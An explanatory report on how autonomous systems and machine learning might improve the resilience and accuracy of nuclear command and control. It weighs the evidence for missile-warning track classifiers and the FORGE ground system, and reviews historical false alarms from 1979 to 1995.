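# Autonomous systems in nuclear command and control: which gains in resilience and accuracy are demonstrated and which are speculative

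## What nuclear command and control does, and what better would mean

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of people, procedures, sensors, computers and links by which a country's leaders learn of an attack, decide how to respond and send orders to their nuclear forces. Computers have done part of this work since the 1950s. Some military officials and scholars now argue that autonomous systems, which carry out a task without a person directing each step, could do more of it, and that this would make NC3 harder to break and less prone to error. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) lists many such gains but describes many of them as "speculative". Most of the public record on NC3 concerns the United States.

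### From a satellite to a launch crew

When a missile leaves its silo several thousand kilometres from the United States, an infrared satellite registers the heat of the engine, and an alert comes up at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado. According to Hruby and Miller (2021), in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, analysts there check that the detection is genuine, look for the same object on ground radar, and verify its path and likely target. If they think the alert is an error, they do not pass the warning on. The US government's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review lists five functions of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) and calls this one detection, warning and attack characterisation. It includes both noticing a launch and attack assessment, which means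 judging whether the launch is an attack, by whom and on what.

*On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), by a former Pentagon adviser, traces the rest of the path through an imagined first strike. The command centre at the Pentagon links the president with the defence secretary, senior officers and Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces (presidential decision-making conferencing). The president chooses among responses that planners have prepared beforehand or adapted to the crisis (adaptive nuclear planning), and proves his or her identity with codes from a card. The Pentagon centre then sends a short encrypted order by several routes at once, including by satellite and from aircraft whose very-low-frequency signals reach submerged submarines. Working in pairs, crews check the order against sealed codes before they act (receipt and execution of presidential orders). The remaining function,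 management and direction of nuclear forces, is continuous and includes keeping weapons, crews and equipment ready and, after a strike, finding out what has survived. An intercontinental missile leaves perhaps 15 to 30 minutes for all of this, and a missile from a nearby submarine only a few.

American practice is to seek agreement between two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar. It is unclear how strict the rule is. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, write that an alert goes out only when two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. Hays thinks satellite indications alone might be enough to wake the president, and notes that the usual name for the rule, "dual phenomenology", appears in no unclassified government document.

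These steps rely on a large, old system with approximately 204 component systems, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2025). Shanahan (2025), a retired Air Force general, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that the Air Force alone owns more than 100 of them. Most serve conventional as well as nuclear operations.

Nuclear command and control must ensure that weapons always work when the president orders their use and that no one can ever use them otherwise. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whom Horowitz and colleagues cite, considers it effectively impossible to meet both demands in full. Automation can help meet one at the expense of the other. According to reports that Horowitz and colleagues collect, Washington and Moscow stopped aiming missiles at each other after the Cold War, and their leaders could accept this partly because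 computers could restore the old targets within ten seconds. According to the same reports, a Russian missile that launched without a flight plan would automatically revert to its wartime target in the United States, so the automation that helped leaders accept the change also makes an accidental launch more dangerous.

### Measuring resilience and accuracy

Resilience is the ability to keep working, or to recover, after attack, jamming, intrusion or breakdown. It can be measured once the damage, the task and the deadline are specified. For example, an engineer could measure what share of test orders reaches the submarines within five minutes when two relay stations are destroyed and one radio band is jammed, and how long the rest of the network takes to recover. The gain from a new routing program is the difference between these measurements before and after it is installed.

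Accuracy is how often the system's outputs (warnings, assessments, messages or options) are right. For warnings, a single percentage is misleading because the base rate of real attacks, their share of everything the system examines, is close to zero. No state has ever fired nuclear missiles at another, so a warning system that never warned of an attack would so far have a perfect score. False alarms and misses therefore need to be counted separately. A false alarm is a mistaken warning of attack that passes beyond the sensor operators to commanders or leaders. Sensors also produce false tracks, which are detections that look like missiles but are not, and operators dismiss almost all of these at once. A miss is a real launch or attack that the system fails to report.

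Reducing false alarms can increase missed launches, and vice versa. Any detector needs a threshold, such as the amount of heat that counts as a missile. If engineers raise the threshold, the detector mistakes fewer fires and glints of sunlight for missiles but also misses more faint missiles. The two-sensor rule has a similar effect. Suppose, for illustration, that a satellite and a radar each mistake one harmless event in 1,000 for a missile, each miss one real launch in 100, and err independently.

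| When a warning goes up | Harmless events that trigger it | Real launches missed |
|---|---|---|
| Only when both sensors agree | 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in a million | 1 − 0.99² ≈ 2 in 100 |
| When either sensor reports | 1 − 0.999² ≈ 2 in 1,000 | 1/100 × 1/100 = 1 in 10,000 |

Governments weigh false alarms and misses differently. Horowitz and colleagues report that US officials worry first about false alarms, whereas Chinese officials, who fear a surprise strike on their nuclear forces, worry more about misses. A developer's report of fewer false alarms is therefore incomplete without the miss rate on the same data. If that rate went up, the developer may only have moved the detection threshold.

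The one-in-a-million figure also depends heavily on the assumption that the errors are independent. A common-cause failure is one fault or attack that disables several supposedly independent parts together. Suppose the satellite and radar data pass through the same computer, which corrupts both in the same way once in 10,000 events. The rate of false warnings is then about 101 in a million, roughly a hundred times the calculated rate, and better sensors would hardly reduce it.

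In November 1979, someone loaded a training tape into a working NORAD computer, and the warning system showed a Soviet attack. The security scholar Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, argues that an AI combining all the warning data would almost certainly have taken the tape for a real attack, since a realistic tape contains the same data a real attack would produce. This is a thought experiment, but it ​illustrates a general design problem, because a program that reads every sensor is itself a component that all the sensors share.

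### Four kinds of automation

Fixed-rule automation follows if-then instructions written by people. The same input always gives the same output, and the program fails when it meets conditions that no rule covers. NC3 has used it for decades. Hays starts with SAGE, the American air-defence network of the 1950s, whose computers turned radar data into tracks and guidance for interceptors. By the 1970s, warning satellites relied on automatic recognition of infrared signatures to distinguish missile plumes from the background. Horowitz and colleagues add a 1968 Strategic Air Command network that, once a person had started it, could keep transmitting orders even if an attack then destroyed the command centres. According to Mishra and Reiner's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025), missile warning still relies on rules of this kind, and human operators validate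 the result.

In machine learning, engineers supply examples instead of rules, and the program adjusts its internal numbers until it captures the patterns in them. It can handle relationships that nobody could write down. However, its answers are probabilities, the reasons for them are hard to recover, and it may fail on cases unlike its examples. This last limitation affects some NC3 tasks more than others. Hruby and Miller note that recordings of real ballistic-missile launches exist, though engineers may have to add simulated data for newer missiles. There are no recordings of preparations for a surprise nuclear attack.

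Language models are machine-learning systems, trained on very large bodies of text, that summarise documents, answer questions and draft text. Agents also plan a series of steps and carry them out, often by operating other software. Mishra and Reiner describe the AI now entering NC3 as narrow, meaning it is built for single tasks such as detection or predicting equipment failure.

Evidence about one kind of system does not automatically apply to another. A rule-based filter's long service is weak evidence that a machine-learning program would work well in the same role, because the two fail in different ways. Writers may also use the same terms for different systems. Horowitz and colleagues used "autonomous systems" mostly to mean rule-based ones, and they judged the machine learning of 2019 too immature to run nuclear tasks without human control. Lin writes mainly about machine learning,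 while Hruby and Miller cover both kinds.

### What advocates and analysts say automation could improve

Together these three works cover most of the gains that people claim for autonomous systems in NC3.

| Job | Claimed gain | Where the claim appears |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting launches | Operators find threats and false cues faster in crowded data; fewer false alarms | Horowitz and colleagues |
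| Judging attacks | Faster resolution of conflicting signals | Lin |
| | Scanning of intelligence for unusual military activity | Horowitz and colleagues |
| Carrying orders | Software picks the best surviving route at each moment | Hruby and Miller |
| | Uncrewed aircraft stand in for lost satellites; networks repair themselves | Horowitz and colleagues |
| Defending and maintaining equipment | Automatic detection of intrusions | Hruby and Miller |
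| | Replacement of parts just before they fail | Lin |
| Preparing options | Better plans and flight paths before a war; courses of action during one | Lin |
| Preventing unauthorised use | Continuous screening of staff; recognition of people at the door | Lin |

Two of the works also discuss automatic retaliation, which Hruby and Miller reject as too risky.

The gains for communications, maintenance and cyber defence are mostly in resilience, and those for warning and planning are mostly in accuracy. Speed is a gain across all of these functions, but it is distinct from both resilience and accuracy. A faster warning helps if it gives the people who must judge it more time. Hays hopes that clearer data would leave time for longer conferences with more participants. Several experts at a February 2026 roundtable, summarised in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence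 and Nuclear Risks* (2026), worried about the opposite. One panellist pointed out that delay can itself calm a crisis because it gives diplomats and other human channels time to work.

The catalogues are thin evidence, as their compilers acknowledge. Hruby and Miller say they hypothesised most of their applications from general knowledge of AI and nuclear systems. Lin presents his as possibilities and offers six conditions that make a use less risky, including low stakes and time for people to review the output. Two of the other conditions, a commercial counterpart and a clear truth against which to check the output, also indicate where good evidence is likely to exist. Predicting when a part will fail meets both, because airlines do it and the part either fails or does not, whereas reading an adversary's intentions in a crisis meets neither.

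### A scale for the evidence

We can compare such varied claims on a four-step scale. A program that predicts when a warning radar's cooling pump will break down can illustrate each step.

1. In service in NC3. Crews at the radar use the program in their daily work.
2. Tested on real NC3 data. Engineers have run the program on the radar's own maintenance records and compared its predictions with the pumps that did fail, but the crews do not yet use it.
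3. Shown in comparable systems. An airline has used such a program on its aircraft and counted fewer breakdowns.
4. Argued only. Someone has explained why the program ought to work on the radar, and nobody has published a trial.

Each claim belongs at the highest step that public evidence supports, and that evidence must concern the specific gain claimed. Crews' use of the pump program, for example, does not put "AI makes warning more accurate" at the top of the scale. Use in service shows that a military accepted a system, but a careful test on recorded data may reveal more about its error rates than years of use in which nobody counted the errors. Evidence from comparable systems is limited in a different way, since no enemy is trying to deceive the program that monitors an airline's pumps. Much of the published evidence also comes from the commands that want these systems or the companies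 that sell them.

### How far adoption has gone

Informed accounts of how AI is used today seem to conflict. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, June 2026) said that nuclear AI was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. The department was focusing on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, though some nuclear projects continued, such as AI for NC3 cybersecurity. Shanahan, writing nine months earlier, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems. By contrast, the Institute for Security and Technology calls AI an "unavoidable reality" in many of the capabilities that feed NC3, and participants in the Federation of American Scientists roundtable took it as settled that some NC3 components already contain AI.

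Most of the conflict comes from how the sources use their terms. The institute counts older, narrow tools as AI, including the rule-based software that has sorted sensor data for decades, and it includes outside systems that supply NC3. NORAD's Pathfinder program, which Mishra and Reiner cite, merges data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture. NORAD itself reports that the program helps operators assess threats faster. Shanahan is referring to the formal core of NC3, and he thinks AI is almost certain to spread through neighbouring systems. Scharre and Depp were answering a question about priorities, and a department can have a lot of old automation while giving new nuclear projects low priority. Strategic Command's March 2025 statement to Congress, which Hays quotes, referred to opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML into the nuclear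 systems architecture", which implies that the gap still existed.

Some of the higher estimates also rest on inference. Saltini and colleagues say that much of NC3 is classified and that they have "connected the dots" from public documents. One example is a naval data link that the defence company BAE Systems is developing. They expect its next version to include AI, based on official statements about what Strategic Command wants, but the company's description does not mention AI.

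The record is even thinner outside the United States. In Russia, according to Hruby and Miller, an automatic warning goes straight to the leadership, while a duty officer reports through a separate channel and may argue that the warning is a mistake. They also quote the Russian researcher Petr Topychkanov, who says that autonomy is widely used in Russian early warning and nuclear command but has never replaced the human in the loop, the person who must approve an action before it can happen. China has not disclosed how its warning process works. In 2021 it still relied on ground-based sensors and was due to receive Russian help with a system that probably includes satellites. Saltini and colleagues think that China can adopt new technology quickly because its NC3 is simpler and has no Cold War hardware to accommodate. Britain and France have promised to keep humans in charge of nuclear decisions,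 but that promise does not cover what their computers do before the decision. Britain's best-known provision for lost communications involves no automation. The prime minister writes letters telling submarine captains what to do if every link fails.

Lin writes that the public does not know how any particular country uses AI for any particular purpose in nuclear command and control. Every verdict could therefore be wrong in either direction, since a gain that is "argued only" in the open literature may have been demonstrated in secret trials, and a system that officials praise may have failed them. The directives under which the United States certifies equipment for NC3 are also classified, as Hays points out, so an outsider who learned that an AI component had passed would still not know what standard it had met.

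## Telling missile launches from false tracks

The main American satellites for detecting missile launches belong to the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space-Based Infrared System* lists six satellites in geosynchronous orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, where each stays over the same region of the Earth. Other SBIRS sensors are on satellites in long elliptical orbits, which give a better view of the far north. Until recently SBIRS shared the work with the Defense Support Program, a series of satellites that began in 1970. The Space Force retired the last two in September 2026, according to *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026).

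### From a point of heat to a track

A burning rocket engine emits strongly in the infrared, but from such a distance its plume is little more than a bright point in the image. SBIRS has two types of sensor, according to *Space-Based Missile Warning, Tracking & Defense*, a product page from its manufacturer, Lockheed Martin. A scanning sensor sweeps a wide area and returns to each spot after an interval, while a staring sensor records a smaller area more often. Other hot or bright things can also stand out, such as sunlight glinting off clouds or water, and Albon notes that the Defense Support Program's sensors picked up forest fires and volcanic eruptions. Software compares each image with the expected background and registers a detection wherever the difference exceeds a threshold.

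A single detection could be almost anything, so the software predicts where a moving object would appear in the next image and links the first detection to any it finds near that place. A chain of such detections is a track. Random glints rarely line up into a smooth path, so this step removes many of them, but it can also remove real targets. *Small Aerial Target Detection for Airborne Infrared Detection Systems using LightGBM* (2024) tested this with infrared sensors on aircraft. Rules about the path greatly improved precision (the share of reported targets that are real) but lowered recall (the share of real targets that are reported). Most of the lost targets had appeared in one image, with no detection close by in the images before and after.

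The remaining tracks go to a classifier, a program that labels each one real or false based on features such as speed, altitude and motion. A ballistic missile under power climbs, accelerates more and more as it burns fuel, and tips over towards its target. A forest fire stays in place, and an airliner keeps a steady speed and height. A single satellite records only the direction of a bright point, so the software needs a second satellite's view of the same point, or an assumption about how such missiles usually climb, to estimate altitude. If the classifier uses machine learning, engineers train it on old tracks that people have labelled real or false. It then gives each new track a score, and a threshold separates real from false.

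Long tracks are easier to classify than short ones. *A Topological Approach for Motion Track Discrimination* (2021) distinguished two classes of moving object by their motion alone. A simple statistic produced more false positives as the tracks got shorter, and a richer mathematical description of the same motion did better at every track length. A warning system can wait for a longer track, but this leaves less warning time.

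Designers also choose which kind of error they would rather accept. *A Two-Stage Deep Learning Detection Classifier for the ATLAS Asteroid Survey* (2021) describes a program that sorts moving points in telescope images. Its designers weighted the training four to one towards keeping real objects and accepted that more false detections would get through.

At Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado, an alert sounds when a track looks like a missile. In the procedure that Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First Warning* describes, an operator checks the track's trajectory and developing profile, and a second experienced operator confirms the reading. The crew then notifies the Combined Space Operations Center, which warns the forces in danger. Each false track that reaches the screen takes up some of the crew's attention.

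### The False Track Reduction project

The best-documented attempt to reduce that burden is False Track Reduction using Machine Learning. It began as an entry in "Fight Tonight", a staff ideas contest at Space Systems Command, which buys the Space Force's equipment. Anita McCorvey, who directs support for the command's space sensors, won the 2022 round with her team. They received $3 million towards a total budget of $5.4 million, according to the command's press release, *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023). The defence contractor Northrop Grumman develops the software.

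Operators at the time tracked more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, and for every real event there were some 1,200 false tracks, which the release calls "false alarms". The team expected the number of false tracks to grow as more satellites went up. John Stengel, the Northrop manager responsible, told the defence-technology outlet C4ISRNET that more sensitive sensors also produce more of them.

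The program analyses dozens of features of each track in real time. In a proof of concept on more than 100,000 real and false tracks, it cut the false ones by 80% and discarded no real event. That figure applies to tracks from the geosynchronous SBIRS satellites, according to Reim's *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%*. Northrop Grumman's undated product page *Ground Systems* says that the project uses archived real and false SBIRS tracks, but gives a reduction of 70%. The lower figure might be an early target or the result of a different trial; neither the company nor the Space Force has explained it. Both figures come from the organisations that buy and sell the software.

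It is doubtful whether the program ever entered service. The 2023 release listed operational acceptance, the formal decision that crews may rely on a system, for January to March 2025. In January 2024, Northrop still expected to deliver in early 2025. No notice of acceptance seems to have followed. Space Systems Command announced an SBIRS acceptance on 25 April 2025, but it was for a set of mobile ground stations called Survivable Endurable Evolution. The Space Force may have put the classifier into use without announcing it, delayed it or dropped it.

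### Removing a track or marking it

The Space Force and Northrop describe the program's effect on operators differently. Sodders said the aim was to significantly reduce the number of false events "presented to operators". Stengel told C4ISRNET that the system will still show operators tracks that don't look like real missiles and leave the decision to them.

If the program removes tracks, any real missile it removes by mistake never appears on the crew's screen, and only another satellite or a radar could reveal the launch. If it only marks tracks as doubtful, the crew can still catch the mistake. But they still have 6,500 tracks a month to look at, so the program can only save them time on each one, and how much depends on how far they trust the marks.

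Officials could describe either design as having a human in the loop. In the first design, a person approves every warning, but nobody approves the dismissals, which is where real launches would be missed. The proof of concept counted real events "discarded", which fits a program that removes tracks. A mixed design could remove the most obvious false tracks and mark the doubtful ones. No public source shows how its developers would separate the two.

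### How much an 80% cut changes

If there is one real event for every 1,200 false ones, about 5 of the 6,500 events a month are real. The table assumes that the number of real events stays constant and that the program removes only false tracks from the screen. The last row spreads the tracks evenly over a 30-day month.

| | Before | After a 70% cut | After an 80% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| False tracks a month | 6,495 | about 1,950 | about 1,300 |
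| Real events a month | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Real share of all tracks | 0.08% | 0.26% | 0.4% |
| Average time between tracks | 7 minutes | 22 minutes | 33 minutes |

The 80% cut in false tracks would save a crew a lot of work, since a new track would appear about every half hour instead of every 7 minutes. But more than 99 in 100 of the remaining tracks would still be false. For real events to make up even half of what operators see, the program would have to remove about 99.92% of the false tracks.

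An 80% cut in false tracks may not cut false alarms by 80%. The few false tracks that could deceive a trained crew probably resemble real missiles closely, so they are also likely to be the hardest to remove with a classifier based on speed, altitude and motion. Some famous false alarms, such as the one caused by a training tape in 1979, did not come from a satellite's false track. The project's published results report the operators' workload but not the number of false alarms.

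The figure of 5 real events a month is uncertain. Grim, in *A Changing of the Guard for Missile Warning Guardians*, reports that the general in charge of Space Operations Command, which operates these systems for the Space Force, said in July 2025 that its missile-warning unit had tracked thousands of missile launches in two years. Even 2,000 launches in that time would come to 83 a month. The wars in Ukraine and the Middle East account for part of the increase, and the two statements may also count different things, since the unit operates radars as well as satellites. With 83 real events among 6,500 tracks, the real share would start at 1.3% and rise to about 6% after the program cuts false tracks by 80%. The program multiplies the ratio of real to false tracks by five in either case, but the share of remaining tracks that are real depends on how many real events there are.

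Counts of all events vary at least as much. Buckley Space Force Base once reported about 8,000 infrared events a year, roughly a tenth of the rate in the 2023 release.

### What zero misses can prove

The claim that the program discarded no real event matters more than the cut in false tracks, which means little without the miss rate. How strongly the test supports that claim depends on how many real events it included.

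Suppose the program has a true miss rate of p, meaning that it wrongly discards each real track with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that it gets n real tracks right in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score, set this chance at 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a test on n real cases produces no misses, we can say with 95% confidence only that the miss rate is below about 3/n.

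The Space Force has not published how many of the 100,000 tracks were real. If the sample had the natural mix of one real track to 1,200 false ones, it held about 83 real tracks, and the upper limit on the miss rate is 3/83, or about 3.6%. The true rate could be anywhere from zero to that limit. At the limit, with 5 real events a month, the program would discard about two real launches a year. The engineers may well have added real tracks from many years of archives, in which case the limit would be far lower.

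| Real tracks in the test, none missed | Upper limit on the miss rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 83 | 3.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Showing a miss rate below one in 10,000 would thus require 30,000 real tracks, which would take 500 years to collect at 5 a month.

Even these limits assume that the test was fair. A program can score perfectly on tracks it was trained on, and the published account does not specify whether the engineers tested it on separate ones. The real tracks also need to be independent of one another. Fifty launches of the same missile from the same site provide much less information than fifty different launches, because a program that recognises one of the similar launches will probably recognise the rest.

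The warning system may still catch a launch that the classifier misses, because several satellites may detect it and radars may pick up the missile later. In a large attack, a classifier that discarded 3.6% of tracks at random would still leave nearly all of them on the screen. The danger is greater with a single missile, or when the classifier makes the same error on every missile.

### New missiles and large raids

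A new type of missile could produce such a shared error. Northrop's program compares tracks with profiles of known weapons, and Stengel told C4ISRNET that developers must add new or modified weapons to the training scenarios. Until they do, the program's score on old missiles is weak evidence of how it will perform on the new one. The rule of three does not help, because it applies only to future launches that resemble those in the test.

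Several weapons already depart from the familiar launch pattern. Lockheed Martin is building the successors to SBIRS partly to detect boosters that are "faster burning and dimmer", according to a company release on I-Connect007. A faint engine produces fewer detections and a short burn leaves a shorter track, so the classifier has less data. Some hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound, glide and manoeuvre after the boost phase. BBC's *'Sparring in space'* reports that Russia and China have also tested fractional orbital bombardment systems. These put a weapon into orbit and bring it down before it completes a circuit, so its early path can resemble an ordinary space launch.

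During a large raid, most tracks may come from real missiles. Iran launched about 120 ballistic missiles, 30 cruise missiles and 170 drones at Israel on 13 April 2024, and some 200 ballistic missiles on 1 October. At 6,495 false tracks a month, about 9 appear in an average hour. If 200 missiles produced 200 tracks in the same hour, about 96% of all tracks would be real. Removing the false ones would then save very little work, while a miss rate of 3.6% would mean missing about seven missiles.

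Joining detections into tracks also becomes harder when missiles fly close together. With ten bright points in one image and ten in the next, there are 10!, or more than 3.6 million, ways to pair them. Software can rule out most pairings because they would require impossible speeds, but crossing or neighbouring paths may remain ambiguous. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit acknowledged these difficulties in September 2026, when it asked companies for AI tools to interpret space and missile threats. According to the request, existing tools have trouble separating closely spaced objects, tracking emerging threats and keeping threat models up to date. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) adds that bidders should show significant gains in speed and accuracy over existing systems. The Pentagon must therefore have some way to measure how well existing systems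 perform, but it has published no such measurements.

Lieutenant General Douglas Schiess said that the system provided the necessary warning during the April 2024 raid but "wasn't good enough" because of latency (U.S. Space Force, *Space Force, Air Force leaders discuss Missile Defense Strategy*). Crews did better in October. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Even Better’* attributes the improvement to training based on the April data, shorter reports, the removal of data bottlenecks, and software updates that improved the data display. *Seconds Matter* (Ayre, 2026) reports that one SBIRS crew cut its processing time by more than 38% while tracking nearly 200 missiles. Neither account mentions machine learning. The two raids are good evidence that practice and better tools speed up warning, but they did not test automated track sorting.

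### FORGE

A larger program, the Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution (FORGE), is replacing the ground system that turns satellite data into warnings, and has already put new processing software into use. DefenseScoop (2025) reports that FORGE's complexity caused trouble in development and that the Space Force split it into four parts: a common framework of hardware and operating software, data processing, satellite control, and relay stations. The framework arrived in April 2024. On 23 September 2025, the 11th Space Warning Squadron at Buckley accepted the second delivery, which added the data processing.

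Space Operations Command expects the software to work "with more accuracy at a faster cadence". Space Systems Command also promises more accuracy, along with longer tracking and faster detection. Neither command's announcement gives accuracy figures, such as rates of false tracks or missed launches before and after the change, and neither mentions FORGE using machine learning.

SciTec, which wrote the processing software, describes "AI/ML throughout the stack" and says this dramatically increases sensitivity, so that crews can detect more and stealthier threats sooner (SciTec, 2025). If this is right, American missile warning already uses machine learning, although SciTec does not specify for which tasks. Greater sensitivity alone does not make warning more accurate, since it normally also produces more false tracks.

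FORGE's data processing has not yet taken over the most critical work. The 2nd Space Warning Squadron carries out what the Space Force calls its "no-fail mission" around the clock, and Sodders writes in *Sense, Make Sense, Win* that FORGE will support that mission in early 2027. There is also no public assessment of FORGE by an independent tester. The Pentagon's testing office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), reports each year on major systems, but its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) has an entry for the SBIRS mobile ground stations and none for FORGE. An independent test would be worth having, because DOT&E found only 4 of the 11 systems of all kinds whose operational effectiveness it could judge that year to be fully effective.

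### Evidence for each claim

The False Track Reduction project ranks above FORGE for accuracy on the four-step scale because the project published a result from recorded tracks, even though only FORGE is known to be in use.

| Claimed gain | Step on the evidence scale |
|---|---|
| Fixed rules distinguish missile plumes from the background | In service in NC3 |
| Machine learning removes 70–80% of false tracks | Tested on real NC3 data, by the developer and buyer |
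| It does so without losing real launches | Tested on real NC3 data, with an unpublished number of real tracks |
| FORGE makes missile warning more accurate | Argued only; the software is in service, but no error rates are public |
| Classifiers sort new missile types and large raids reliably | Argued only |
| Fewer false tracks lead to fewer false alarms | Argued only |

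## Judging whether a launch is a nuclear attack

Once operators accept a track as a real missile, commanders must judge whether the launch is an attack, because armed forces also fire missiles in tests and training, and scientists launch rockets. This step is called attack assessment. The fullest public account of how American commanders carry it out dates from 1980, when the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked Senators Hart and Goldwater to investigate after two false alarms that June. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes the procedure and gives the number of times commanders had used it.

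### From a detected launch to a verdict

After a satellite registers a launch, a second kind of sensor, usually a ground radar, confirms it by picking up the missile some minutes later. Sunlight on a cloud can look like engine heat to a satellite but gives no radar echo, so if both sensors indicate a missile, something is almost certainly flying.

Officers also look for faults in their own equipment. In 1980, the satellites and the radars that watch for submarine-launched missiles sent data directly to four command posts: NORAD, Strategic Air Command (which ran the bombers and land-based missiles), the Pentagon's command centre and its alternate in Maryland. NORAD also analysed the data and sent its results to the other three, so duty officers there had two displays of any submarine attack. A difference between the displays suggested a fault in a computer or a communications line.

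Early in a missile's flight, software can give only a range of possible landing points, called a threat fan. On 15 March 1980, Soviet forces fired four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands, in the north-west Pacific, as a training exercise. The sensors correctly detected the missiles, but one missile's fan included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, according to *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980), a memo from a White House military aide.

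Finally, commanders use intelligence and their knowledge of politics to consider whether the other country has announced a test, whether its bombers and submarines have moved, and whether it has any reason to attack.

These checks take place in telephone conferences at three levels. Hart and Goldwater's counts cover January 1979 to June 1980.

| Conference | Who takes part | Number held |
|---|---|---|
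| Missile display, routine | Duty officers | 3,703 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | Duty officers | 147 |
| Threat assessment | Senior commanders as well | 4 |
| Missile attack | The president and all senior officials | 0 |

The routine conferences followed either a physical event that a sensor detected or a change to the sensors. A program that removes most false tracks could make these conferences much rarer. It would have done less to prevent the four threat assessment conferences. Better sorting of radar tracks might have prevented the one in October 1979, when a falling rocket body looked like a missile launch on radar. But the March 1980 conference concerned real missiles, and the other two originated in NORAD's computers.

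### Four false alarms

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's displays showed a massive Soviet attack. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, found that test data had entered the live warning computers. How it got there is unknown, although the incident is often blamed on someone loading a training tape by mistake. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), engineers were testing the computers with software that simulated an attack, and its output somehow reached the regular display. After four months of investigation, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that his staff could not reproduce the failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

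Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard. The alarm ended when officials looked at the raw satellite data and found no launches (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*). NORAD's superiors had previously refused its request for a separate test computer for lack of funds, but after the alarm it got one for $16 million.

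The next serious alarm came at about 2.26 a.m. on 3 June 1980. A display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles and, 18 seconds later, more. Officers telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, and bomber crews started their engines as a precaution. The display cleared and then showed land-based missiles. Later the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched missiles. Officers at all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were false, because no sensor had detected anything, the numbers did not develop as they would in an attack, and the displays at different posts showed different attacks.

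NORAD had been testing its lines by constantly sending attack messages with zeros where the number of missiles would go. Investigators found that a faulty chip in the equipment that assembled these messages had changed some of the zeros to twos at random. The error came back on 6 June, when NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the cause. But engineers could not get the suspected chip to fail again in further tests, according to a memo to President Carter that the National Security Archive published. Hart and Goldwater denied that the country had come close to nuclear war, but GAO (1985) told Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

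The Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983 began in a satellite sensor. Computers at an early-warning bunker south of Moscow reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more. Forden and colleagues worked out that the satellite, an American missile base in Montana and the sun were in a straight line at that moment. High clouds could have reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensor. They call this explanation a guess, but it fits with a change the Soviet Union apparently made the next year, assigning another satellite to watch the same missile fields from a very different angle.

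The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he recalled that the system rated the alert's reliability "highest". A separate group of operators told him they had registered no missiles, but the rules required him to rely on the computer readouts. He found it suspicious that the alert had passed all 28 or 29 levels of checks so clearly. He also thought nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. Even so, he put the odds that the attack was real at 50-50.

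On 25 January 1995, Russian radars detected a real rocket, which Norwegian and American scientists had launched from Norway to study the northern lights. On the low-resolution radars, its speed, its height and the way it shed its stages and nosecone matched an American Trident submarine-launched missile. It was flying away from Russia, but across the path that land-based American missiles would take to Moscow. A warhead exploding there could have blinded the radars before a larger attack. Norway had sent notice in December of a launch window of nearly four weeks, but the notice apparently did not reach the radar crews.

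Forden and colleagues infer that Russian satellites watching the American missile fields showed no launches. The Russians reportedly followed the rocket for about ten minutes before ending the alert. How far up the alarm went is disputed. President Yeltsin said he had used his nuclear briefcase. In Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020), Podvig said the alarm was highly unlikely to have reached Yeltsin, and he thought it plausible that officials had staged the briefcase scene the next day.

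### What better software would have changed

Three kinds of software might have helped in these cases: track classifiers, fault detection (which looks for errors in the equipment or the messages), and fusion (which combines data from several sources into one estimate). Nobody has replayed all four alarms through modern programs, so the entries below are judgements about what was plausible.

| False alarm | Classification | Fault detection | Fusion |
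|---|---|---|---|
| 1979, test data | No: the simulated attack was realistic | Yes: labels on test data would have exposed it | Only with a separate feed of raw sensor data |
| 1980, faulty chip | No: there were no tracks to classify | Yes: a simple message check | Yes, with direct sensor feeds |
| 1983, sunlight | Perhaps | Unlikely: no part had broken | Yes, with a second viewing angle |
| 1995, research rocket | Little: the radar images were too coarse | No | Yes, if the data included Norway's notice |

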